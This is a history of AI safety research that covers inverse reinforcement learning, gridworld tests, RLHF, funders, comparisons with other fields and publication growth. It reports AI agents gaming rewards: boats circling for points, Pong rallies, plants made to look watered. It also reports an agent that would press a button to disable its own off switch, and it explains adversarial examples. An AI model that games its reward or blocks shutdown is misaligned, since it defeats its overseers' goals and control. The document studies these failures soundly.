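In inverse reinforcement learning, which Stuart Russell proposed in 1998, a robot works out a person's goals by watching what she does. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, found two flaws in using this method to align a robot with its owner. First, a robot that adopted her goals as its own would start wanting coffee for itself after seeing her make it every morning. Designers can easily fix this by having the robot satisfy her preferences instead of copying them. The second flaw is harder to fix. The method assumes she acts as if nobody were learning from her, but making coffee quickly, as she would if she were alone, is a poor way to teach the robot to make it.

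Their alternative is a game in which the person and the robot receive the same reward, but only the person knows what earns it. In their example, the person wants paperclips and staples. A paperclip is worth θ to her and a staple is worth 1 − θ, where θ is a number between 0 and 1 that the robot does not know. She first makes two items while the robot watches, and the robot then makes either 90 items of one kind or 50 of each.

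If θ is 0.49, she slightly prefers staples. Two staples are worth 1.02 to her, and one item of each kind is worth 1.00. But if she makes two staples, the robot may conclude that she cares mainly about staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9. If she makes one of each, the robot can infer that she likes both about equally and make 50 of each, worth 50. She gives up 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.1 on the robot's, so even without being told to teach the robot, she does best by teaching it.

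Hadfield-Menell and colleagues tested the idea on a simulated navigation task with 500 random sets of preferences. A program played the human. The robot learned the program's preferences better when the program chose informative routes than when it took the best route for itself.

None of this work used deep learning. The theory used a mathematical result from 2013, but the rest relied on older tools, so researchers could have started on the problem well before neural networks became popular. The work was also far from practical use. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) reports a method for solving larger games, including one about cooking, but describes real-world value alignment as still far off.

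Researchers also applied an old method to one of MIRI's problems, an agent's incentive to stop people from switching it off. In 2016 Laurent Orseau of DeepMind and Stuart Armstrong of FHI showed that some learning algorithms do not acquire this incentive when people override their actions. One was Q-learning, which its inventors had described in full in 1992. It estimates the value of each action, assuming the agent will choose as well as possible afterwards.

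In *AI Safety Gridworlds*, Leike, Martic and colleagues (2017) turned this problem and seven others into small games on boards of at most 10 by 10 squares. In each game, the agent receives a reward, and researchers also keep a second score, hidden from the agent, based on what they actually want.

In the off-switch game, the agent gets 50 points for reaching a goal and loses one point for every step. On the way it must cross a square where it has a 50% chance of getting stuck until the game ends after 100 steps. It can prevent this by taking a detour to press a button. Suppose the direct route takes 7 steps and the detour takes 13 (both numbers are invented).

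| Route | Reward if not stopped | Reward if stopped | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Direct | 43 | −100 | −28.5 |
| Via the button | 37 | Cannot happen | 37 |

An agent that maximizes reward will press the button to disable its off switch. The hidden score counts only the games in which nothing stops the agent, so the direct route scores 43 and the route through the button scores 37.

Leike and colleagues tried two recent deep reinforcement learning algorithms on the games. Both learned to earn the visible reward quite well but did badly on the hidden score whenever the two differed. This was unsurprising, since neither algorithm had any way to learn what the researchers wanted.

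Researchers could have built the boards in 2009, because much simpler algorithms can play games this small. Deep reinforcement learning made the problem more tractable in the sense that it gave them a better reason to care about the results. One of the two algorithms extended DeepMind's Atari player, so a failure on a tiny board now involved a method people were using to build impressive systems.

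The games were still hard nine years later. In *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, Çağatan and Zhao (2026) gave text versions of them to four language models without explaining the rules. In one game, the agent is supposed to water tomatoes but can instead make all the plants look watered. GPT-5-mini, a small OpenAI model, got a visible score of about 13 and a hidden score of about 3. The gap grew when the researchers trained smaller models on the visible reward.

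Their results also show how a hidden score can mislead. One model did very well on the off-switch game because it mistook the square that stops the agent for an object to collect. In a boat-racing game, GPT-5-mini appeared to cheat by moving back and forth between two squares to collect reward, but it may just have been playing badly, since it earned only about 9 of roughly 50 available points.

Karnofsky had once doubted that safety research would outlast the methods of its day. The games, at least, have done so, since language models, which came from a different line of research, still fail several of them.

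### Work that needed deep learning

In December 2016, Jack Clark and Dario Amodei of OpenAI described an agent that had learned to play CoastRunners, a boat-racing game. Players are supposed to finish the race, but the game awards points for hitting targets along the course. The agent found a lagoon with three targets that kept reappearing. It drove in circles there, crashing into other boats and catching fire, and scored about 20% more than human players without ever finishing.

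The agent found the trick by playing, which required a method that could learn a visually complicated game from the screen. But researchers had known for years that optimisation could produce surprises like this. Amodei and colleagues mention an evolutionary algorithm that was supposed to design a circuit for keeping time but instead produced a radio that picked up regular signals from a nearby computer. The 2010 edition of Russell's textbook describes a robot vacuum cleaner that gets rewards for cleaning up dirt, so it repeatedly dumps and cleans up the same dirt.

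The boat example made reward hacking easier to believe in and explain. It was a modest scientific result, because nobody can estimate how common the problem is from one agent in one game.

In *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences* (2017), Christiano, Leike and colleagues tried to avoid bad scoring rules by learning the reward from people. Their method, an early form of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), repeats three steps.

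1. The agent acts, and an algorithm trains it to earn as much predicted reward as possible.
2. A person watches two clips of its behaviour, each one or two seconds long, and picks the better one.
3. A neural network called the reward predictor adjusts its estimates to fit the person's choices.

If the predictor gives the clips total rewards of R₁ and R₂, the method assumes that

probability that the person prefers clip 1 = exp(R₁) / (exp(R₁) + exp(R₂)).

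For example, if the estimated rewards for two clips are 3 and 2, the person should choose the first about 73% of the time. If she chooses the second, training adjusts the estimates to fit her choice better. The steps run at the same time, so people keep judging new behaviour as the agent learns.

| Task | Human comparisons | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Eight simulated robotics tasks | 700 per task | Nearly as good as training on the true reward |
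| Seven Atari games | 5,500 per game | Substantial learning on most; better than one standard method at Enduro, but stuck on the first level of Q*bert |
| Backflips by a simulated robot | 900 | Consistent flips with upright landings |
| Running on one leg | 800 | Success |
| Keeping level with other cars in Enduro | About 1,300 | Success for much of the time |

The backflip is the most interesting result because nobody knew how to write a scoring rule for it. The researchers taught it in less than an hour by choosing the clips that looked more like a backflip. They gave that feedback themselves, whereas contractors who had never seen the method did most of the judging on the standard tasks.

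Other researchers had already trained agents from comparisons. A similar method from 2012 worked on systems that could move in only four ways, and it required people to choose the relevant features by hand. Christiano and colleagues used neural networks for both the agent and the reward predictor, so they could train robots with dozens of moving parts and agents that played games from the screen. Of the four projects, this is the one that most plausibly could not have been done in 2009.

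The experiments in "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" (2017) were cheap enough that a graduate student could afford to repeat parts of them. The paper estimated that 5,000 comparisons took about five hours of work, which would cost $36 at the American minimum wage, and that the computing for one Atari game cost about $25.

The experiment produced a new example of reward hacking. When the researchers collected all the comparisons at the start of training, one agent playing Pong learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so it kept up endless rallies. It had exploited gaps in what the predictor had learned. Companies later used versions of the method to train commercial language models.

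### The authors and their connections

*Concrete Problems* had six authors, at least three of whom had close ties to the organisers. Amodei and Steinhardt had discussed strategy with MIRI in 2013 and advised Open Philanthropy, and an FLI grant supported Paul Christiano. Parts of the paper grew out of informal essays by Steinhardt and Christiano. *Concrete Problems* thanks Holden Karnofsky, Nick Beckstead and Daniel Dewey of Open Philanthropy for helpful discussions.

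Other papers show similar links. Christiano and Amodei worked on the human preferences project with Jan Leike, who had been at FHI before joining DeepMind, and Shane Legg, a DeepMind co-founder who had spoken at the Singularity Summit in 2010. Leike and Legg also worked on the gridworlds, along with Victoria Krakovna, a co-founder of FLI. FLI and Russell's new centre helped fund the research on cooperative inverse reinforcement learning, but so did DARPA, the American military's research agency, and an automotive research centre at Berkeley.

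These ties are too common to be a coincidence, but the choice of papers makes them look more common than they were. People remember these four projects as early milestones of AI safety partly because their authors belonged to the community that tells the field's history. A researcher who made robots explore more safely but never used the term "AI safety" would probably be missing from the list.

The ties also do not show who influenced whom. If Amodei talked to MIRI because he was already worried about AI, he might have written something similar without the meeting.

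The problems themselves are better evidence. Safe exploration and distributional shift already had large literatures outside the organisers' circle, and people would have kept working on them anyway. Side effects and reward hacking had received less attention, and some of the earlier work on them came from that circle. Armstrong had asked for help with the mathematics of low-impact agents in 2012, and Dewey had written about agents that tamper with their rewards. The work on oversight drew heavily on Christiano's essays.

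The newcomers did not adopt MIRI's mathematics, but several studied questions that MIRI and FHI had been asking. Without the organisers, machine learning researchers would probably still have noticed that agents cheat, since anyone could read the textbook and the radio example. But they might have treated each case as a separate bug and taken longer to see a shared research problem.

### Workshops and publication counts

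*Concrete Problems* came out in June 2016, and two meetings on AI safety took place within about a week. One was a workshop on reliable machine learning, which Steinhardt helped to organise, at the International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML), one of the field's leading conferences. Students could present safety work to their own profession there without attending a separate event for people worried about superintelligence.

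The White House science office and Carnegie Mellon University held the other meeting in Pittsburgh on 27 and 28 June. Ed Felten, a senior White House technology official, had come up with the idea the year before. Between 70 and 100 people watched the talks at any one time. Amodei presented the new paper, and Richard Mallah spoke for FLI. Eric Horvitz, Tom Mitchell and Tom Dietterich, who had all been in Puerto Rico, also spoke.

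Most of the programme was about making current systems reliable, such as those in cars and hospitals. When Horvitz raised superintelligence, much of the audience seemed amused. An attendee who took the long-term risk seriously was surprised that almost nobody else did, and suspected that alarming press coverage had put people off. That is only one person's impression, but it suggests that publicity may have made some experts less receptive to the narrower kind of AI safety.

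Many participants had a different reason to care about accidents. Andrew Moore, who led computer science at Carnegie Mellon, feared that a few accidents could turn the public against AI and lead to a freeze on research. A National Security Council official compared this risk to the European backlash against genetically modified crops. People with no interest in existential risk could therefore support safety research to protect AI's reputation and funding.

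Publication counts also suggest that much of the growth happened outside the organisers' network. In *AI safety*, Juric, Sandic and Brcic (2020) searched three databases for work from 1985 to 2019 in eleven areas, including ethics, privacy and fairness. They adjusted the search terms until about 90% of the results they sampled were relevant. They found that research activity had risen significantly since 2015, mainly because of work on interpretability, the study of how AI systems reach their decisions. Work on value alignment also grew strongly from a small base, while reward hacking and interruptibility remained small topics.

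Conferences and grants aimed at existential risk probably do not explain most of the growth under this broad definition. *Expert Systems with Applications* published the most technical papers in the count, and more than 900 papers listed fuzzy systems, an older approach to AI, among their keywords. Few of these researchers are likely to have been following MIRI. Juric and colleagues think applications in areas such as medicine and transport drove the fastest-growing topics.

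The count is less informative about research under the narrow definition. The rise may partly reflect growth in AI research as a whole and in the number of journals. The databases also omit much of the work shared on blogs, and MIRI later stopped publishing most of its results. A keyword search can miss early papers on reward hacking, which may use another name for it.

### DeepMind and OpenAI

Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in London in 2010. Peter Thiel, who also funded the Singularity Institute, became an early investor after he met Hassabis and Legg through the Singularity Summit. When Google bought the company in January 2014, for a reported £400m, the founders reportedly insisted on an ethics board to oversee the use of their technology. The sale came before *Superintelligence* and the Puerto Rico conference, so neither can explain the demand.

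The promised board did not quickly lead to a research team, and Google did not say publicly who sat on it. Farquhar estimated, from what he had heard about hiring, that most of DeepMind's three or four safety researchers arrived almost three years after the sale. DeepMind had not confirmed this. If he is roughly right, the founders' early concern alone cannot explain why the team grew when it did. By late 2016 there were more problems to work on and more people trained to work on them, and DeepMind's own agents had become much more capable.

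OpenAI began partly as a reaction to DeepMind. Elon Musk, Sam Altman and others announced it in December 2015 as a non-profit laboratory, with $1bn in pledges. Musk later sued OpenAI, and the dispute made many of the founders' emails public.

In May 2015 Altman, who ran the start-up investor Y Combinator, wrote to Musk that humanity would almost certainly develop advanced AI and that it would be good if someone other than Google did it first. In June he proposed a laboratory in which safety would be "a first-class requirement". On the day OpenAI was announced, he warned that DeepMind was about to make large counter-offers to the people it had recruited. A few weeks later Ilya Sutskever, OpenAI's research director, told his colleagues that they might share less of their science as they got closer to building powerful AI, but that openness was the right strategy for now because it helped them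 recruit.

The founders wrote these emails before they knew how OpenAI would turn out, so hindsight cannot have distorted them as it can distort a memoir. But they are weaker evidence of motive than they look, because Altman was asking for support from Musk, who had compared AI to nuclear weapons. Altman therefore had reason to mention safety even if he cared mainly about beating Google. Each side in the lawsuit also had an interest in publicising the messages that helped its case.

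Musk has said that he helped start OpenAI after Google co-founder Larry Page dismissed his worries about AI. That fits the emails, but the account also served his lawsuit over what he said was a broken promise to run OpenAI for the public good.

OpenAI had at most one and a half safety researchers a year after its launch, despite the emphasis on safety in the early emails. Google Brain had about the same number and had made no comparable promise. Even if OpenAI's founders sincerely expected to make AI safer by building it themselves and sharing the benefits, that belief would have added very little to the research Farquhar was counting. Open Philanthropy's grant came later, so it could not have paid for these first positions.

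### Why companies paid for safety research

The teams' own convictions best explain the subjects they chose. Legg said in a 2011 interview that AI was his "number one risk for this century", when DeepMind was a small start-up and there was hardly any public pressure or safety funding to respond to. Leike and colleagues chose the gridworld problems with very powerful future agents in mind, although no product in 2017 needed an agent that wouldn't interfere with its off switch. Companies also hired people who already held these views, including the researchers who left MIRI, FLI and FHI, so the organisers' earlier work contributed to the teams.

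Hiring was probably a reason too, though the evidence is indirect. Altman's warning about counter-offers shows how hard the laboratories were competing for researchers, and Sutskever's email shows that OpenAI was willing to choose a policy partly because recruits liked it, but neither man was writing about a safety team. Amodei worked at Google Brain when he published *Concrete Problems* and at OpenAI a year later, so a laboratory that would not let him study safety could easily have lost him to a rival.

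Companies could also expect safety research to protect their reputations. Amodei and colleagues warned that even small accidents could make people lose trust in automated systems. But a company that mainly wanted to reassure the public would probably have advertised its ethics board, because technical papers about toy robots reached few customers. Those papers may still have impressed other researchers and officials.

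The case that product needs drove safety research is strongest for learning from human preferences. Reinforcement learning worked best when someone could write down an exact score for a task, and few useful tasks have one. Christiano and colleagues said that overcoming this limit would greatly expand what the technology could do, so even a company with no interest in existential risk had a reason to fund the work. But OpenAI and DeepMind did the work together and published the method. Rivals who expected an immediate commercial advantage would have been more likely to keep it to themselves.

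These motives did not need to be strong. At Farquhar's rate of $300,000 per researcher, DeepMind's safety team cost about $1m a year, a tiny fraction of what Google had paid for the company. A founder's sincere concern, the wish to keep a valued researcher or a mild worry about bad publicity could each have justified that expense. These small teams are therefore weak evidence of how far the companies would go when safety became expensive.

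## How other fields grew or failed to grow

AI safety had organisers, workable problems and public attention at the same time, while other fields had different combinations of the three. Muehlhauser looked at several fields outside computer science for Open Philanthropy, and there are closer comparisons within machine learning from the same years.

### Bioethics

Until the 1960s American doctors were the accepted authorities on medical ethics, and they mostly treated it as part of doing their job well. Then heart transplants and other new procedures raised questions that good medical practice did not answer. Scandals such as the Tuskegee study, in which researchers left Black men with syphilis untreated, made the questions harder to avoid. Most doctors saw these questions as a distraction, so theologians and philosophers took them up full-time and began to call themselves bioethicists. When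 courts and government commissions wanted advice in the 1970s and 1980s, the bioethicists had already worked through many of the questions.

Foundations paid for much of the early growth of bioethics. Rockefeller money helped start the Hastings Center in 1969, and the Kennedy Foundation funded an institute in 1971 that had 20 full-time scholars and 55 graduate students within three years. Muehlhauser estimates the total at $10m to $20m from the late 1960s through the 1970s. If that figure isn't adjusted for inflation, it is very roughly $45m to $90m in 2017 dollars, or two to four times Farquhar's estimate of AI safety spending from 2014 to 2017.

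The effect on medical training was large. In 1972, none of the 94 American medical schools that answered a survey required a course in medical ethics. By 1984, 84% of schools required a course in medical ethics or bioethics.

New technology, scandal and foundation money arrived together in bioethics, so it is hard to tell how much each contributed to the field's growth. The same is true of AI safety. But Muehlhauser quotes the historian Robert Baker, who points out that Europe had the new technology too. European medical societies had kept their authority over ethics, and bioethicists there remained second-tier experts. The American Medical Association, by contrast, had left ethics to each doctor's conscience since 1903.

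So a powerful new profession required a gap that existing experts were not filling, as well as new medical technology. The comparison is weaker evidence about the role of the foundations, because Baker does not compare American and European donors. Muehlhauser's impression was that bioethics would have grown much more slowly without the foundations, though he thought it hard to be sure.

AI researchers had left a similar gap by paying little attention to long-term risk, which helps explain how a philosopher and a self-taught theorist became leading authorities on it. The bioethicists had taken over a subject from doctors and annoyed many of them, whereas the organisers of AI safety recruited Russell and other established researchers. By 2016 machine learning specialists were writing the best-known papers.

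### Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology

Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology both had committed advocates, press coverage and donors who kept them going for decades, yet neither attracted much scientific interest. Cryonics means preserving people at low temperatures in the hope that future medicine can revive them. Companies had preserved only about 250 people this way by the mid-2010s. Molecular nanotechnology is Eric Drexler's 1980s proposal for tiny machines that would build almost anything by placing atoms precisely.

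Muehlhauser noticed that advocates of both ideas had sought a popular audience before doing much technical work, and had been dismissive of the scientists closest to them. Those scientists resented the attention the advocates received, and some wrongly assumed that a lot of money had come with it. By one account, specialists in freezing living tissue called the cryonicists frauds, changed their society's rules to keep them out, and threatened to boycott the only supplier of suitable storage vessels. Muehlhauser warns that this account comes from a cryonicist. Drexler had little role in the US government's nanotechnology programme, which favoured more feasible work in chemistry and materials science.

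Cryonics and molecular nanotechnology may have stayed small simply because reviving frozen people and building Drexler's machines looked impossible. Muehlhauser allows that this could be the whole explanation. If so, early publicity did not stunt these fields, and chemists would have stayed away from Drexler's work regardless of how his supporters behaved.

The early history of AI safety doesn't settle the matter either. The Singularity Institute had also sought a popular audience first, whereas FLI started with a private meeting of leading researchers. The field then grew, which fits Muehlhauser's account, but by then deep learning had also made the danger seem less far-fetched.

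The two failures show that devoted organisers, donors and publicity can persist for decades without producing a scientific field. They are evidence against the claim that coordination alone is enough, though their donors may have been much poorer than Open Philanthropy's.

### How Muehlhauser chose his cases

Muehlhauser picked fields mainly because they resembled AI safety as Open Philanthropy saw it in mid-2016 and because good histories were available. He was especially interested in cases where philanthropists had tried to grow a young field. He studied bioethics fairly thoroughly and the others quickly.

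It makes sense to compare fields that started in similar ways, but if all of them had determined organisers, the comparison cannot show how often fields grow without them. Relying on published histories adds another bias, because people seldom write books about fields that never got going. Suppose organisers tried to build 100 fields and succeeded with 20, and historians wrote about 18 of the successes and 8 of the failures (all the numbers are invented). Someone who read every history would find a success rate of 69% (18 of 26), when the real rate was 20%. Because of this bias, Muehlhauser's finding that the obvious methods of field-building "often work" should be discounted by an unknown amount.

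He did include some cases with different mixtures of causes.

| Field | Organisers and money | Other conditions | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Law and economics | One energetic organiser, Henry Manne, and at least $4.45m from conservative foundations in 1985–1989 | Many important questions that few people had studied | Part of mainstream legal scholarship by the 1980s |
| American geriatrics | 560 grants worth $451m from one foundation by 2012 | An existing medical specialty and an ageing population | Much faster growth than without the foundation, in Muehlhauser's view |
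| Environmentalism | Seed money for many groups, but little central direction | A sharp rise in public concern | A mass movement and a series of major laws |

Environmentalism is the best evidence that public attention helps a cause grow. Between 1965 and 1970, the proportion of Americans who named pollution among the problems needing more government attention rose from 17% to 53%. Environmental groups multiplied, and the largest ones got most of their support from individuals and small donors. But public concern is likely to do more for a movement than for a research field like AI safety, because anyone can join a movement by paying a subscription or going to a march, while a research field needs trained people, jobs for them and something for them to study.

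Law and economics was more like AI safety. Douglas Baird, later dean of a leading law school, remembered it as "an open field begging for people to do great work", and once had an article accepted within four days of getting the idea. Henry Manne's seminars taught law professors enough economics to join the field. Easy problems and a good organiser appear to have reinforced each other, so their effects are as hard to separate here as in AI safety.

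### Adversarial examples

An adversarial example is an input that someone has altered, often too slightly for a person to notice, so that a machine learning system gets it wrong. This can happen with a simple linear classifier, which multiplies each pixel value by a weight and adds up the results. If an image has 100,000 pixel values and the weights have an average size of 0.01, changing every value by 0.01 in the worst direction moves the total by 100,000 × 0.01 × 0.01 = 10, which may be enough to change the classifier's answer from "cat" to "dog".

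Christian Szegedy and colleagues at Google and several universities reported in December 2013 that large neural networks could be made to misclassify images by changes too small for people to notice. Anyone with a trained network could repeat the experiment and measure how often a new attack or defence worked, which made this unusually tractable for a safety problem at the time.

However, *Wild Patterns* (2017) traces the subject to 2004, when researchers worked out how to fool spam filters. It lists a workshop in 2007 and a yearly security workshop that had reached its tenth edition by 2017, and says that Szegedy's paper brought the subject considerable attention from 2014. AI safety has a similar history, in which years of organised work came before a surge of interest once neural networks became successful. But the specialists who worked on fooling classifiers before 2014 were established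 computer scientists with a working research programme, so they had less to overcome than the early AI safety researchers.

Counts from several sources are consistent with a surge after Szegedy's paper. *AI Security Research Should Better Incentivize Defense Research* (2026) examined attack and defence papers cited in later security surveys. It found few of either until about 2015, then growth from around 2016, with attacks outnumbering defences. Carlini's (2018) reading guide, last updated in November 2019, linked to a list of more than 1,000 papers on adversarial examples. The list had 13,697 entries when its updates stopped in September 2025, according to Waseda University's *New pages*. The university continued the list using a program trained on the original, and found another 2,806 papers in the following year.

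Neither FLI nor Open Philanthropy had funded any AI research when Szegedy's paper came out, and *Wild Patterns* shows that adversarial machine learning already had its own workshops. This is the closest example of a field that had modern methods but not AI safety's organisers, and it grew fast. The comparison is imperfect, partly because companies could see why someone might want to fool a spam filter or a driverless car, whereas a robot that resists its off switch was still imaginary. Some people from AI safety also moved into the field later. Jacob Steinhardt, for example, co-wrote a paper on defences against adversarial examples.

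Explainable AI, which tries to make a system's decisions understandable to people, began to grow quickly at about the same time. *From Anecdotal Evidence to Quantitative Evaluation Methods* (2022) reviewed only 5 papers from 2014 and 3 from 2015, but the number rose steadily from 2016. The number of AI researchers also began to rise in 2015, according to *Horizontal and Longitudinal Comparisons Among AI Subfields* (2026), which covers 13 leading AI conferences. When several neighbouring topics start growing within a year or two of each other, a shared cause is more likely than a separate group of organisers for each.

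### Fairness

Fairness research studies how automated decisions, such as those about jobs, loans or policing, can treat some groups worse than others. Moritz Hardt and Solon Barocas held the first workshop on fairness, accountability and transparency in machine learning on 12 December 2014, at the NIPS conference in Montreal. Their NIPS announcement, *Fairness, Accountability, and Transparency in Machine Learning*, mentioned growing public anxiety and a White House report from earlier that year that warned about the social harms of big data. Public attention played a part, but it concerned discrimination rather than superintelligence.

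Fairness research also had its own organisers. The mathematician Cathy O'Neil attended the workshop and described it on her blog, mathbabe, in *Fairness, accountability, and transparency in big data models* (2014). She recalled that when she left her job to study these questions in 2011, nobody else was thinking about them, as far as she knew. She credited Hardt and Barocas with bringing lawyers, computer scientists and policy experts together. O'Neil was an enthusiastic participant, but she did not organise the workshop.

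The workshop became an annual event, and FAT/ML (2018) announced the fifth for that July. A separate conference grew out of it, and ACM FAccT (2018) expected more than 450 people to attend in New York in February 2018. FLI's Asilomar conference had brought together just over 150 a year earlier, though attendance was by invitation. Companies also took an early interest. Microsoft's *Big Data, Machine Learning, and the Social Sciences* is nearly a transcript of a talk from the first workshop.

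Fairness research is therefore a good example of a field that grew without AI safety's donors, though not of one that grew without coordination. Hardt and Barocas held their first workshop before Musk announced his gift to FLI. Farquhar's spending estimates leave out fairness, so they can't be used to compare its funding with AI safety's.

*Whose Safety?* (2026) counted 318 conference papers on AI ethics accepted in 2020 and 34 on safety. This ninefold gap overstates how much larger fairness research was, because the ethics category is broader than fairness and because safety researchers published a lot on blogs and in preprints. Still, by this measure, five years of grants had not made AI safety grow faster than neighbouring fields, unless it had started from a much smaller base.

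### Difference-in-differences

Economists often estimate a cause's effect by comparing how much two groups changed, when the cause affected only one of them. This method is called difference-in-differences. For research topics it works best with logarithms, because fields tend to grow by multiplying rather than by adding a fixed number of papers each year. If S is the number of AI safety papers and C the number on a comparison topic, the estimate is

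D = (ln S at the end − ln S at the start) − (ln C at the end − ln C at the start).

The growth of AI safety divided by the growth of the comparison topic is then e to the power D. *Whose Safety?* provides counts for both topics from the same conferences. These counts cover only 2020 to 2025, so they can illustrate the method but not explain the growth of 2014 to 2017.

| | 2020 | 2025 | Growth | Change in logarithm |
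|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI safety | 34 | 1,282 | 37.7 times | 3.63 |
| AI ethics | 318 | 1,213 | 3.8 times | 1.34 |
| Difference | | | | 2.29 |

Since e^2.29 is about 9.9, the growth factor for safety papers was roughly ten times that for ethics papers. The two fields were much closer in absolute terms: safety added 1,248 papers, only 353 more than the 895 that ethics added.

The result depends heavily on the small starting number. If the 2020 count missed ten safety papers, including them would lower the difference from 2.29 to 2.03 and the multiple from 9.9 to 7.6. Any estimate for 2014 would be less reliable, since there were even fewer papers to count.

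The earlier comparison of safety spending with startup deals had the same form, and it covers the right years. Between 2014 and 2016, the natural logarithm of safety spending rose by 1.32 and that of startup deals by 0.81. The difference of 0.51 corresponds to the same extra growth of two-thirds. We could credit organisers with that growth only if we assumed that safety spending would otherwise have risen in proportion to startup deals, and there is little reason to believe that.

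A neighbouring research topic makes a better comparison because it shares more of AI safety's circumstances, but the organisers are also more likely to have affected it. Suppose their work tripled the number of safety papers and also increased papers on adversarial examples by half. Dividing 3 by 1.5 would give the impression that they had only doubled the field. If they had instead drawn researchers away from fairness and reduced its papers by a quarter, dividing 3 by 0.75 would give a fourfold effect. Critics who say that AI safety diverts attention from present harms are claiming that something like this second case happened.

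Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, analysed 6,442 papers from 2020 to 2025 and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within either AI safety or AI ethics. This separation makes spillovers through shared projects less likely. Donors and journalists could still connect the two subjects, however, and the communities may have been less separate in 2015.

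Whether research on adversarial examples overlaps with AI safety depends on how AI safety is defined. *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, from the Georgetown University research centre CSET, treats robustness as one of the three areas, and adversarial examples are a central problem in robustness. Under that definition, research on adversarial examples is part of AI safety, so the two can't be compared as separate fields.

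Keyword searches are also unreliable, because they pick up many papers unrelated to the field described here. CSET's *Who Cares About Trust* found the words "safety", "reliability" and "robustness" used widely across AI research. ETO's *Who cares about trust?* cites a count of about 30,000 English-language articles on AI safety over five years. Roytburg and Miller searched twelve conferences, had a language model check the results, and classed only 2,874 papers as purely about safety.

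A broad definition doesn't affect the growth estimate if it inflates the count by the same factor every year, because the logarithms cancel. A change in vocabulary can distort the estimate, however. If half of the relevant papers used the term "AI safety" in 2014 and all of them did in 2017, the count would double without any new research and add 0.69 to the estimate. The review of explainable AI gives a similar reason for its low early counts: researchers may not yet have been using the terms "interpretability" and "explainable AI".

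Relabelled work would make the organisers look more influential, as in Farquhar's spending series. A better count for 2014 to 2017 would use several comparison topics instead of one, and readers would sort papers by the problem they study, without seeing the keywords.

### The cost of changing what scientists study

Knowing how much money it usually takes to redirect a scientist also helps in judging the donors' influence. Myers studied this in *The Elasticity of Science* (2020), using the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research. The NIH normally lets scientists propose their own subjects, but it also runs competitions on narrow topics such as childhood brain tumours, with about $2m to $3m set aside for each.

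Scientists who win funding usually differ in other ways from those who don't, so *scientist led or mission oriented* (Myers, 2019) compares scientists whose proposals were equally good but whose chances differed because of unrelated limits on NIH budgets. The winners published more than the losers, and their papers were closer to the topic of the competition. Both effects faded after four or five years.

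Myers also used scientists' decisions about whether to apply to estimate how much money it takes to get them to change direction. A scientist gives up more by entering a competition far from her previous work, so she should need a larger expected reward. He estimated that it took roughly $4m to make a scientist willing to change her research by 30%, on a scale based on how similar the new project was to her old work. Similarity mattered much more than money. According to the American Economic Association's *Nudging science in new directions* (2020), being among the 1% of scientists closest to a topic had about 100 times as much effect on applying as being at the 80th percentile. But the competitions also seemed to attract more productive scientists, which Myers thought might more than make up for the cost.

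A Swedish study found that winning a grant had less effect. *Research grant funding as a device for directing scientific attention* (Mancuso and Broström, 2023) examined 21 calls for proposals on set topics between 2011 and 2018. It used software to measure how closely each scientist's papers matched the text of the call, then compared applicants with similar scientists who had not applied. Applicants moved towards the topic more than non-applicants, whether or not they won funding, and winning did not increase the shift.

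Mancuso and Broström suggest that writing a proposal gives people new ideas and contacts, which they keep even if they lose. If that happened in FLI's 2015 round, counting only the 37 winners would understate its influence, since more than 250 other teams had also spent time on the subject. But people may instead have applied because they were already moving towards AI safety. Matching applicants with similar non-applicants cannot fully remove this problem, because past papers do not show what a scientist plans to do next.

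FLI's awards averaged about $190,000, less than a twentieth of Myers's $4m estimate. Taken literally, his estimate implies that the awards could not have moved many established researchers far from their previous work. This fits Open Philanthropy's observation that some winners seemed to be continuing research they would have done anyway.

The number does not transfer easily to AI safety, though. A medical researcher who changes subject may need new equipment, samples and staff, while a machine learning researcher can often reuse the same computers and code. A tiny field can also start with the few scientists who are already interested, without having to persuade typical ones.

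Imagine 1,000 researchers whose prices for switching to AI safety are spread evenly between nothing and $8m, so that the average is Myers's $4m. A donor with $7m could not afford two researchers at the average price, but if he could find the cheapest ones and pay each exactly her price, he could recruit 41 for an average of about $168,000. These prices are invented, and no donor would know the real ones in advance, but a field with a dozen full-time researchers could have grown several times over this way. The next 41 researchers would cost about three times as much, so the method would become less effective as the field grew.

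Myers studied scientists who already had careers in a subject, while many people entering AI safety were students still choosing a subject. The students had less expertise to give up, and a grant of $60,000 a year could cover much of the cost of a doctorate. His estimates therefore give little reason to doubt that small grants affected what students worked on, even if the grants changed few professors' research.

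## Growth after 2017 as a test of the explanations

Funding, public attention and the number of workable problems all grew between 2014 and 2017, but in later years they did not always grow together. Open Philanthropy spent heavily for several years before many safety papers appeared at the main conferences. In November 2022, a major new donor collapsed and OpenAI released ChatGPT. In 2024, one of the field's two original institutes closed and the other turned from technical research to communications and policy, but the number of papers more than doubled that year.

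### A safety method becomes a product, 2018 to 2021

Funding grew first. Open Philanthropy awarded $43.2m for technical AI safety in 2017, most of it in the grant to OpenAI, and $81.7m in 2021, the highest year. These figures come from the 2026 dataset of events and grants whose total for 2016 matches Farquhar's estimate.

For a while this money had little visible effect on the main machine learning conferences. *How much of ML research is about AI safety* used a language model to read the title and abstract of all 55,794 papers that three leading conferences accepted from 2019 to 2026. Only nine of the 2019 papers, or 0.3%, were about AI safety under a fairly narrow definition that excludes fairness and everyday reliability.

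This is hard to reconcile with the view that grants quickly produce research. It is easier to explain if grants mostly train people, since a student funded in 2017 might not publish a good paper until 2020 or later. The count also leaves out blogs and workshops, where a lot of safety work appeared.

*AI safety field growth analysis 2025* estimates the staff of about 70 technical organisations and finds that growth picked up around 2020. But it assumes that each organisation has always been its present size, so DeepMind appears to have had 30 safety researchers since its founding in 2010. The estimate therefore reflects when organisations started, and it dates much of their hiring too early.

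In the same year, OpenAI published GPT-3, a large language model trained to predict the next word in a huge amount of text. If someone typed in a question, the model might produce an answer or five more questions in the same style, because both are plausible continuations, so it took skill to get useful work out of it.

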